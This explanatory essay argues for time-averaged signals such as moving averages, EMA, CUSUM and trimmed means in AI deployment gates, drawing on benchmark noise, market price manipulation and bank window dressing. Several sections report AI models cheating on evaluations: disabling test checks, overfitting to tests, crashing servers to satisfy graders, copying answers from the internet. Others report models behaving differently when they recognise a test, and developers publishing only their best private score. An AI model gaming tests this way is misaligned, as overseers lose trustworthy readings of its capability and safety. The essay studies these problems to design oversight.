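# Time-averaged rather than instantaneous signals for AI deployment decisions

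## What a deployment gate reads, and how one reading can mislead

A deployment gate is a rule that allows, restricts or stops the use of an AI model when a measurement crosses a threshold. Companies that build large models use such rules to decide whether to release a model, keep it running or treat it as dangerous. Most of these measurements are snapshots, meaning a single reading or a batch of readings from one moment. A time average instead draws on readings from a longer period, so one lucky or doctored result cannot determine the decision by itself. Factories have charted such averages for decades to tell a drifting machine from a single bad part. Averaging delays the response to a real change, because on the first day the change looks the same as a one-day jump.

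Nobody appears to have tested a complete time-averaged release gate for AI. Arguments for or against one have to rely on evidence about its parts, such as how noisy test scores are and how often models cheat, and about similar rules in other fields.

### Signal, threshold, decision rule, action

Suppose a company sends its chatbot 1,000 harmful requests every week and counts how many it fulfils. The count is the *signal*, and the company has set a *threshold* of 20. Its *decision rule* specifies how to compare the count with the threshold. For example, the company might act if any single count exceeds 20, or only if the average of the last four does. The *action* is what the company then does, which could be tightening filters, postponing a launch or withdrawing the chatbot entirely. Averaging changes only the decision rule, so it can't correct for badly chosen requests.

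The choice of signal can matter more than any later arithmetic. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents (models that work through a task with software tools) on the 500 real programming bugs in SWE-bench Verified. In one set-up, an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview fixed an average of 34.4% of the bugs in a single attempt. The figure was 52.9% if one success in five attempts was enough, and 15.5% if all five had to succeed. The highest figure is probably the most relevant to misuse, since an attacker can try again, while the lowest is the most relevant to whether an assistant is dependable.

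### The release decision, the live alarm and the capability threshold

The release decision is the most familiar gate. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety tests inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. It adds that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests that someone built. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that, until recently, outside testers often examined only the final version, shortly before launch. It argues that such testing could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development.

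Once the model is in use, a monitor scores its traffic, and a high score can lead the operator to block an answer, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic describes enforcing its usage policies in real time as one layer of protection, alongside its tests for harmful outputs. The monitor produces many readings, so they are easy to average, but the harm may continue while the operator waits for enough of them.

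A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to add precautions or stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The signal for a threshold is usually a handful of test results per model, far fewer readings than a live monitor produces.

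### Random noise

A model's score varies between runs even when nobody cheats and nothing changes. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times through all 500 bugs. Within each combination, where every run used the same setup, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one combination, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so a gate with a 25% threshold could have passed or failed the same model depending on the run. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory removes chance. Most researchers nevertheless run each task once and report the result.

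Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise quite well. The standard deviation for that Qwen set-up was 1.4 points, and the average of ten independent runs has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √10, or about 0.4 points. Ten runs in one afternoon would work as well as ten over ten weeks, so this sort of noise is a reason to take more readings but only a weak reason to use a longer window.

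The machinery used to run a test can also affect its scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing the computing resources given to agents moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups. The top entries on such rankings are often only a few points apart. Anthropic recommends averaging out the noise by running tests at several times and on several days, which is a form of time-averaging. This helps with conditions that vary from day to day, but a server that is short of memory on every day of the test will produce the same wrong score each day.

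### Manipulation by the developer, by outsiders and by the model

The developer has the strongest motive to distort a reading and the most control over it. For example, it can enter many private versions of a model in a public ranking and publish only the best score. Outsiders can also distort a reading, because many tests run on software that anyone may inspect. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving a single task. They did this to expose the benchmarks' weaknesses, but someone with worse intentions could exploit the same ones.

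There is more data on the model itself than on any other potential manipulator. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported on a search through the centre's old test logs. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, so that the solution undermines the measurement. According to CAISI's *Background* to the findings, a solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where the model obtains information that gives the answer away, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

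| Test | What models did | Kind of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
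| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are small, and they pool many models, so they don't show how the models differ. The model o4-mini passed five of its 498 SWE-bench tasks by overfitting to the tests, which added one percentage point to its score, while CAISI found no such case for GPT-5, o3, Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, several models passed the same few faulty tasks. GPT-4o, for example, sent one server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. A second run of that test would have had the same faults. Failed attempts were far more common than successes. Every model in the Cybench logs tried to guess the secret string on at least one puzzle, and no guess worked. CAISI checked each reported success by hand but warns that its search tool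 may have missed others.

Those logs come from older models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model studied in newer cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That rate counts attempts, while CAISI's table counts successes, so comparing them does not show that cheating has increased. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It also found that asking the models about their cheating was little use, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

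CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding runs in which the model cheated if they are rare and marking them as failures if they are common. When a model cheats often, this choice can affect the result more than anything else. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Repeating the same tests for another month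 would probably have produced the same three estimates with narrower margins of error.

Cheating of this kind makes a model look more capable than it is, an error on the side of caution at a capability threshold. A model might also look safer than it is because of evaluation awareness, which is its recognition that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models occasionally change their behaviour in response.

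### Harms that take time to appear

Some readings are accurate but still mislead because the harm has not happened yet. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short-term tests reveal little about performance in real use or effects further downstream. A benchmark grades fixed outputs, so it does not capture how users respond to the system over weeks, or how the model and the data it receives diverge. In a fairly mild case from 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, days after releasing it.

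More test runs on launch day cannot reveal harms that surface later, so someone has to take readings after deployment too. Ho and colleagues describe White House budget office memos that already require US federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before deployment and to keep monitoring them afterwards for changes in how they function. Their argument is legal and institutional, and they do not measure how long such harms take to surface, so the length of a sensible trial period is still largely a guess.

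### A moving average, an EMA and a running total

Readings can be combined over time in several ways, and the invented chatbot's weekly count of harmful requests fulfilled shows how they differ. The count has been 10 for a long time. In week 3 it jumps to 40 and immediately falls back to 10, perhaps because somebody tampered with the test. In week 7 the model gets worse, and the count rises to 30 and stays there.

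A *simple moving average* is the mean of the scores from a recent period, called the window, which here is four weeks. It gives those scores equal weight and excludes older ones.

An *exponential moving average* (EMA) mixes the newest score with the previous average:

new EMA = α × newest score + (1 − α) × old EMA

With α at 0.25, the newest score has a weight of 25%, the one before it 18.75%, and the one before that about 14%. The weights keep shrinking for older scores but never reach zero.

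A *running total* adds up scores without dividing. To be of use as an alarm it should count only the excess over some tolerable level, and it should not go below zero, or else a long quiet spell would build up credit against later trouble. With 15 as the tolerable level:

new total = old total + newest score − 15, or zero if that is negative

Engineers call a detector of this type a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

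| Week | Score | Moving average | EMA | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 15 |
| 6 | 10 | 17.5 | 13.2 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 | 15.0 | 17.4 | 25 |
| 8 | 30 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 40 |
| 9 | 30 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 55 |
| 10 | 30 | 30.0 | 24.7 | 70 |

If the company acts when a score or an average exceeds 20, or when the running total exceeds 35, a snapshot rule gives a false alarm in week 3 and a correct one in week 7. The spike triggers none of the other rules. The EMA and the running total give an alarm in week 8, one week late, and the moving average gives one in week 9.

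The moving average carries the spike at full weight for four weeks and then drops it all at once, so in week 7 the average falls from 17.5 to 15 just as the real trouble starts. The EMA and the running total still include some of the spike at that point, which happens to make them cross their limits sooner; without the spike, both would have crossed in week 9. Unlike the averages, the running total has no ceiling. If the count had settled at 18 instead of 30, neither average would ever have passed 20, but the total, starting from zero, would have grown by 3 a week and passed 35 in the twelfth week at that level.

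With these settings, and from a quiet start, a single score has to exceed 50 to trigger any of the three rules, while 21 is enough to trigger the snapshot rule. A company that wanted to look safe would push the count down, not up, and for the two averages the same arithmetic applies with the sign reversed. The drawback is a delay of a week or two, which may be trivial for a slow drift and very harmful for a jump. One limitation Anthropic lists for its risk assessment is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

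For any such rule, we need to know how much harder averaging makes it to game the gate and how much later anyone notices a real change in the model.

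## How averaging changes the cost of gaming a gate

Suppose a model's true score on a test is 60, and a gate requires 70. The developer reports one reading a week and can raise a reading by up to 30 points with special effort, such as having engineers tune the model's instructions by hand for that week's questions. The questions change every week, so the developer has to start again each time. This is transient manipulation, meaning gaming that takes new effort for every reading it affects. Assume for now that the readings contain no random noise.

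If weekly readings are 60 and the gate requires 70, a developer can pass a gate that uses a single reading by raising that reading 10 points. If the gate uses the mean of 12 weekly readings, the developer must add 120 points in total. If the developer can raise each reading by at most 30 points, this takes at least four weeks of cheating. In general, for a gap of *g* points, *n* readings and a largest possible lift of *c* points per reading, the developer must add *ng* points in total, spread over at least *ng/c* readings.

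The result is different for the median, which for 12 readings is halfway between the sixth and seventh values when sorted. The developer can bring it to 70 by raising seven weekly readings by 10 points each, a total of only 70 points. Raising six readings by 20 points each also works, because the median is then halfway between 60 and 80. Raising five is never enough, however large the increases, because the sixth and seventh values would both still be 60.

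| Largest possible lift in one week | Weeks needed to game the mean | Weeks needed to game the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 3 | 6 |
| 120 | 1 | 6 |

So the better choice depends on how far a developer can raise a single reading, and on whether the effort comes mostly from the points added or the number of weeks raised. If every point takes the same effort, the mean is harder to game, because it takes 120 points, against 70 for the median. If the effort comes mostly from the number of weeks and large lifts are possible, the median is harder to game. The last row can't occur on a test marked out of 100, where a model at 60 can gain only 40 points. It can occur with prices or ratings, which have no ceiling, so one extreme reading is enough to lift the mean past the gate.

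The developer's risk of getting caught grows with the number of weeks it manipulates. If an auditor has a 10% chance of noticing each manipulated week, the risk is 10% for a single reading, 34% for four weeks and 47% for six.

An EMA, which gives recent readings more weight, protects less well against someone who knows the decision date. With α at 0.25, raising the reading by 30 points in the last week and about 13 the week before, a total of about 43, would move the average from 60 to 70. Keeping the date secret would restore some of the protection.

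This assumes that the developer has to repeat the effort every week. If the questions stayed the same and repeating the trick took no extra effort, the developer could use it in all 12 weeks, and using the mean or median would not make the gate harder to game.

### Picking the best of many tries

A developer can game the gate without tampering with any reading by submitting only the highest-scoring of many versions. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only through noise. The typical size of the error in a score is called the standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, the top score will exceed the true value by about two standard errors on average. The excess is about 0.6 standard errors for the best of two versions, 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.5 for the best of a hundred. Scores in the Qwen set-up described earlier had a standard deviation of 1.4 points,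 so choosing the best of 27 runs would add about 2.8 points.

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Some companies privately tested several unreleased versions there and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs.

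To test how much a second try helps, they entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can keep the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from noise.

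The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives two rather different figures, about 100 rating points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objects that the result depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. The simulated versions differ in true skill, so some of the simulated gain comes from finding a version that really wins more votes. Arena considers this a service to developers, and says a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

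A version that wins more votes may be better only at winning votes. In April 2025, Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its site was one Meta had customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that the ordinary version did significantly worse. Collecting more votes would not have corrected this, because the rating may well have been accurate for the model Meta entered.

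Singh and colleagues asked Arena to forbid the withdrawal of scores and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time per company. Arena did neither. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after its release. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, extend this to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, whose score is preliminary until it collects "enough" fresh votes. A version of the policy dated April 30, 2026 has the same rule. Companies may still test several versions and withdraw them before release, but nobody can pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

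Fresh votes help because luck in the old votes does not carry over to new ones. If luck has added 11 points to a version's lead after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will on average cut the error to about 5.5 points. Discarding the old votes would remove that error at once.

A time average protects against selection only if every attempt counts. Suppose a developer tries 27 equally good versions for one week each, picks the best, and then starts a 12-week trial of that version. The trial's average has no selection bias. If the lucky week counts as one of the 12, the bias is about 0.17 of a single reading's standard error. If the developer instead puts all 27 versions through 12-week trials and reports only the best average, the bias is 0.58 of that standard error, compared with two standard errors for single readings. The developer could also bias the result with less testing by abandoning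 any trial that starts badly and beginning again without telling anyone. Counting every attempt at a release gate would mean registering each candidate and its start date before the first reading.

Selection can inflate scores even when nobody tests in private. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out that whoever tops a ranking is likely to have been lucky as well as good. They studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test from the previous section, and estimate that the two joint leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the leader's score was too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points.

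In that analysis, the luck lies in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. A model that suits those 500 programming bugs unusually well will still suit them next week, so repeating the test for 12 weeks would not remove the error. The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. A time-averaged gate would therefore need new tasks over time, even if the test is secret, because the bias comes from sampling and not from leaked answers.

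### Prices averaged over time

Attackers have a lot of experience with averages in cryptocurrency lending. Programs on a blockchain lend one currency against a deposit of another, and the amount they lend depends on the price. Many get that price from an automated exchange, where a large purchase pushes it up.

*ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) gives a simplified example. One ether is worth $400, and the lender requires security worth 150% of the loan, so a deposit of 375 ether allows a loan of $100,000. An attacker buys 5,000 ether on the exchange that the lender uses for its price data, which drives the price there to $1,733. The same deposit now allows a loan of $433,333. The attacker takes the loan, sells the 5,000 ether back and never repays the lender. The sequence can run as one indivisible transaction, which gives other traders no chance to intervene. The attacker may not need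 any starting money, since some services offer flash loans, which require no security because the borrower repays them within the same transaction. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites records of 36 flash-loan attacks with combined losses of more than $418 million.

The usual defence is a time-weighted average price. The exchange keeps a running total of each price multiplied by how long it lasted. To get the average over a window, the lender subtracts the total at the start from the total at the end and divides by the time elapsed. A false price that lasts only an instant barely changes this average. To change it much, the attacker must keep the price false for a good part of the window, which a flash loan cannot finance. Meanwhile, other traders can profit at the attacker's expense by selling at the inflated price.

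Suppose an attacker controls *k* of *n* equally spaced readings and wants the average to be *r* times the true price. With an arithmetic mean, each controlled reading must be 1 + *n*(*r* − 1)/*k* times the true price. Uniswap v3, a widely used exchange, adds up the logarithms of prices instead, and *Fee Implied Volatility on Uniswap v3* (2026) explains how to get a geometric mean from that total. With a geometric mean, each controlled reading must be *r* to the power *n*/*k* times the true price. An attacker who controls one reading in 12 and wants to double the average must multiply that reading by 13 for the arithmetic mean and by 4,096 for the geometric mean. If the attacker controls four readings, the factors are 4 and 8.

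*Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) calculates how much an attacker loses by manipulating the price in a standard type of exchange pool, which holds a reserve of each of two currencies. Multiplying the price by *r* costs (√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2) times the reserve of the currency in which the pool quotes its price. Each further increase of the same size costs more than the last until the price has tripled, and less than the last after that.

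Müller and colleagues apply this to averages across several pools at one moment. The formula also applies to successive readings of one pool if the market restores the true price after each reading and the attacker has to pay again. For 12 readings, it gives these minimum costs, as multiples of that reserve.

| Reported price as a multiple of the true price | Single reading | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
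|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 17.7 |

A modest distortion of the arithmetic mean takes almost twice as much effort as the same distortion of the median, because the attacker has to push all the readings instead of seven. A tenfold distortion takes more effort against the median, because the easiest attack on the mean is then one enormous push. Müller and colleagues likewise find that, in pools, means are harder to manipulate slightly but more vulnerable to large distortions. The geometric mean does well in every row because an enormous push affects it only through the push's logarithm.

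Price averages have failed in practice when the window was too short, which Park and colleagues name as the main cause of an attack on the lender Inverse Finance in April 2022. A longer window makes the price out of date. Park and colleagues also cite research showing that, even with a long window, manipulators can reduce their costs by colluding with the miners who assemble the blockchain's records.

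Most evidence on how well the alternatives work comes from people proposing a new one. Bai and colleagues tested their own price feed, which estimates a running median, on 4.13 million prices from 2022 and 2023. By their own measure, it resisted manipulation 75.4% better than a time-weighted average and lagged 49.3% less. The arithmetic above makes the direction of these results believable, but the percentages depend on the measure and the windows they chose. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, report that a package of defences reduced price distortion in simulated attacks from 55.56% to under 5%. The package combined a time-weighted average with a circuit breaker, secure hardware and other measures, so it is impossible to say how much the averaging contributed.

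### The 4 pm currency fix

The WM/R 4 pm fix is a daily exchange rate that investment funds use to value their holdings. In 2013 the press reported allegations that large banks had colluded to rig it. On 15 February 2015 the administrator widened the window for calculating the rate from one minute to five, so researchers could compare trading before and after the change. The method samples one trade per second and takes medians.

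Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2018), in *Fixing the Fix?*, assessed the change for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. They generated artificial prices, inserted a few false trades and recalculated the fix. The five-minute window halved the effect of the false trades, but the effect was below one basis point (a hundredth of a per cent) with either window, because a few outliers barely move a median. The researchers warn that their simulation leaves out other kinds of manipulation, such as dealers sharing information about their customers' orders.

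The drawback of the longer window was easier to see. Many funds try to trade at exactly the fix rate, and they missed it by more after the change. Across all traders, the typical gap between their prices and the fix rose from 1.22 to 7.07 basis points. In a simulation, the longer window alone roughly doubled the gap. Evans and colleagues attribute some of the rest of the increase to wider spreads between buying and selling prices.

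They also found that a suspicious pattern, in which prices jumped around 4 pm and then fell back, had disappeared by 2015. The scandal had already changed how the banks traded, and the researchers decline to say whether that change or the longer window was responsible. The evidence that the longer window made manipulation harder therefore comes largely from the simulation.

Later data suggest that lengthening the window further would achieve little. In *To fix or not to fix, the Fix*, Benenchia, Galati and Lepone (2025) recalculated the fix for six currency pairs from 2015 to 2023 using 10- and 20-minute windows, and found that results varied by currency and gains in robustness were limited. They concluded that the five-minute window remains broadly effective and that the costs of another change could outweigh its benefits.

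Evans and colleagues suggest an alternative to the median that would transfer easily to other gates. They call the median an extreme choice because it resists outliers very well but estimates the average price imprecisely. In their simulations, a mean that drops the highest and lowest 5% of readings, or pulls them in to a limit, was almost as robust and much more precise. Suppose the gate for the model that scores 60 drops the two highest and two lowest of the 12 weeks and averages the other eight. The developer then needs at least five manipulated weeks and at least 100 points in total. Both figures lie between those for the mean (four weeks, 120 points) and the median (six weeks, 70 points).

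### Banks at the end of the quarter

Bank regulation comes closest to a direct comparison between a snapshot and an average. Regulators set a minimum leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures. A bank can raise the ratio by shrinking its exposures for a few days around the reporting date. The easiest exposures to shrink are repos, which are very short loans against securities. BloombergQuint's *European Banks Exploit a Weakness to Cut $145 Billion in Trades* describes a typical deal, in which a bank sells US government bonds to a fund and agrees to buy them back the next day.

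The practice, known as window dressing, is large enough to show up in aggregate figures. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, charted the repos of 23 large banks from 2014 to 2023 and found year-end falls that sometimes exceeded 20% of the third-quarter amounts. Some of this may be seasonal. In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2024) used records of individual transactions to separate the causes and established a causal link between the falls and the banks' wish to report better figures.

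The United States and Britain required banks to report leverage ratios based on daily averages, while France, Germany and Switzerland used end-of-period figures, according to American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt*. Analysts at the Bank for International Settlements found that cycles in dollar repos were especially pronounced where reports used quarter-end figures, and warned that the ratio "may end up being met only four times a year". Finadium describes a study which found that the US dealer subsidiaries of foreign banks removed roughly $170 billion of assets for each quarter-end, while US banks, which also had to report a daily average, did not seem to do the same. Banks in different countries differ in more than their reporting rules, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of averaging, but the results are consistent with the arithmetic.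 If a bank shrinks by 20% for the last day of a 90-day quarter, its reported assets fall by 20% under quarter-end reporting and by about 0.2% under daily averaging.

A bank that wanted its daily average to be 20% lower would have to be 20% smaller all quarter, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Window dressing is real but temporary compliance, and a bank measured on an average has to sustain it. But a false currency trade, or a benchmark answer that a model has copied from the internet, involves no real compliance, so making the cheat continue for longer only produces more cheating.

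### From markets to AI tests

Some AI measurements resemble the bank's exposures. For example, a company might turn on stricter filters in the week when an inspector counts how many harmful requests its chatbot fulfils, then relax them because they annoy customers. If the inspector instead averaged daily counts over a quarter, the company would have to either annoy customers for most of the quarter or report a bad figure. This is probably the most promising use of averaging against gaming by developers, but it requires readings from ordinary operation rather than from an announced test.

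Capability and safety tests before release fit the comparison less well. A trader who holds a price at a false level loses money because other people profit by correcting it. Nobody earns anything by correcting a false benchmark score, so a regulator or customer would have to pay auditors to do it. Without auditors, a developer needs only the effort of manipulating the score to keep it false for another week, and may not need even that after building a trick that works on every version of the test.

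Selection is a greater danger in AI than in currency trading. A developer can easily test 27 of its own models privately and publish only the best result, whereas a bank can't choose among 27 private versions of the 4 p.m. exchange rate.

A gate also has far fewer readings to work with. The currency fix can draw on 300 seconds of trading, while a developer might run an expensive evaluation a dozen times. With 12 readings and normally distributed noise, the standard error of a median is about a fifth larger than that of a mean, so a gate that uses the median resists outliers better but is less precise. To choose between the mean and the median as Müller and colleagues do for exchange pools, a designer would need to know what it costs to raise an AI test score by ten points for one week, and nobody seems to have published that figure. Until someone measures it, dropping the highest and lowest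 readings and averaging the rest is a reasonable compromise, since it performs tolerably whether the developer prefers to inflate one reading a lot or many readings a little.

Finally, a developer may update its model halfway through the window, whereas an ounce of gold or a euro stays the same throughout. If every update restarts the 12 weeks, the developer can escape a bad run of readings by releasing a trivial change, which is another form of selection. If updates don't restart the 12 weeks, good readings from the old version will raise the average for a worse new version and make it more likely to pass the gate.

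## How long an average takes to notice a real change

Engineers describe the trade-off between false alarms and delay with two averages. The false-alarm interval is the average number of readings between alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of readings between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm limit lengthens both, so a short delay can't be judged without knowing the false-alarm interval at the same limit.

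The more often readings arrive, the longer the false-alarm interval needs to be. With an interval of 370 readings, a weekly test would raise one false alarm in seven years and a daily test about one a year. A live monitor that produces 1,000 readings a day would raise almost three a day.

### Four detectors, step by step

Let *x* be the distance of the newest reading from its usual level, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary noise, with positive values meaning worse. Assume for now that the noise is normally distributed and the readings are independent.

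A *single-reading limit* raises an alarm when *x* is above 3 or below −3. Noise alone triggers it with probability 0.27% per reading, so the false-alarm interval is 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings. If the true level worsens by one standard deviation and stays there, the probability rises to 2.3% per reading. The average wait is then 44 readings, because the detector uses only the current reading.

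A *moving average* of nine readings has a third of the noise of a single reading, since √9 is 3, so the alarm limit can drop from 3 to 1. After a lasting shift of 1, the average rises by about a ninth with each new reading and typically reaches the limit at the ninth reading. After a shift of 4, it rises four times as fast and usually passes the limit by the third.

An EMA with α at 0.2 has the same noise as that nine-reading average, so its limit is also close to 1. After a shift of 1, its expected value rises to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and so on, with each step smaller than the last. Without noise, it would take 18 readings to reach a limit of 0.98, but noise usually pushes it over the limit sooner.

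*CUSUM* keeps a running sum *S* and updates it with each reading:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* lowers the sum at every reading, so ordinary noise rarely builds up. For the chatbot's running total in the opening section, the usual count was 10, the allowance 5 and the limit 35. A two-sided version also keeps a mirror-image sum to detect changes in the other direction.

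*Time Weighted Control Charts* is a textbook chapter with a worked series, and its numbers show the sum at work. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* generates random readings with a usual level of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, then raises the level by about 6.6 after the seventh reading. With *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5, the sum develops like this:

| Reading | Value | x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
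| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. A single-reading limit would have been 65, and none of the 15 readings came near it.

### Small lasting shifts and large sudden ones

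The same chapter gives average delays for three of these detectors. The delays are counted in readings, including the one that sets off the alarm, so a delay of 1 means an immediate alarm.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-reading limit of 3 | EMA, α = 0.2 | EMA, α = 0.4 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false-alarm interval) | 370 | 465 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 58 | 38 |
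| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Compared with the single-reading limit, CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across readings, cuts the delay by three quarters for a shift of 1 and adds less than one reading for a shift of 4. It also raises fewer false alarms. The EMA with the larger α is a decent compromise, since it is almost as quick as the single-reading limit on large shifts and far quicker on small ones.

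For the Qwen set-up whose SWE-bench score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, a single-reading limit would need about 44 runs to detect a 1.4-point fall in the true score, and CUSUM would need about 10. Either would need one or two runs to detect a 5.6-point fall. With weekly runs, CUSUM would detect the smaller fall about eight months sooner than the single-reading limit, and the larger one less than a week later.

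CUSUM can detect problems faster just after a change of model, when they are most likely, if the sum starts at half the alarm limit instead of zero. The chapter describes this method, which Lucas and Crosier proposed. It cuts the delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. A developer that restarts its monitoring with every update could use it to recover some of the time lost.

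All these figures depend on independent readings and a well-measured baseline. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lectures, describes a CUSUM with a nominal false-alarm interval of 200 readings. If each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the true interval is 38. Daily tests on the same overloaded server could easily be that correlated. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and run CUSUM on the model's prediction errors. An uncertain baseline can also shorten the interval. A newly released model may have fewer than 100 baseline readings, and in one example from the textbook chapter, even with 100, the alarm limit of an EMA had to be about 15% wider to give 90% confidence in the intended false-alarm interval.

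### The smallest possible delay

No choice of detector can push the delay below a certain floor. Lorden derived the floor in 1971, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM attains the shortest possible delay for a given false-alarm interval, provided its designer has set it for the right size of shift. The theorem concerns the least favourable moment for a change, when the sum stands at zero. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the approximation for long false-alarm intervals:

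shortest delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) / information per reading

Information per reading measures how strong the evidence of a change is in a typical reading taken after it. It is the average, over such readings, of the logarithm of the ratio between the reading's probability with the change and its probability without it. For normally distributed noise and a shift in the mean of δ standard deviations, it equals δ²/2, which is 0.5 for a shift of 1 and 8 for a shift of 4.

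With a false-alarm interval of 465 and a shift of 1, the formula gives a delay of 6.14/0.5, or about 12 readings. A one-sided CUSUM with the same interval needs about 9. The formula's estimate is too high because it leaves out constants that matter unless the interval is very long. It is more useful for showing how the delay depends on the interval and the shift.

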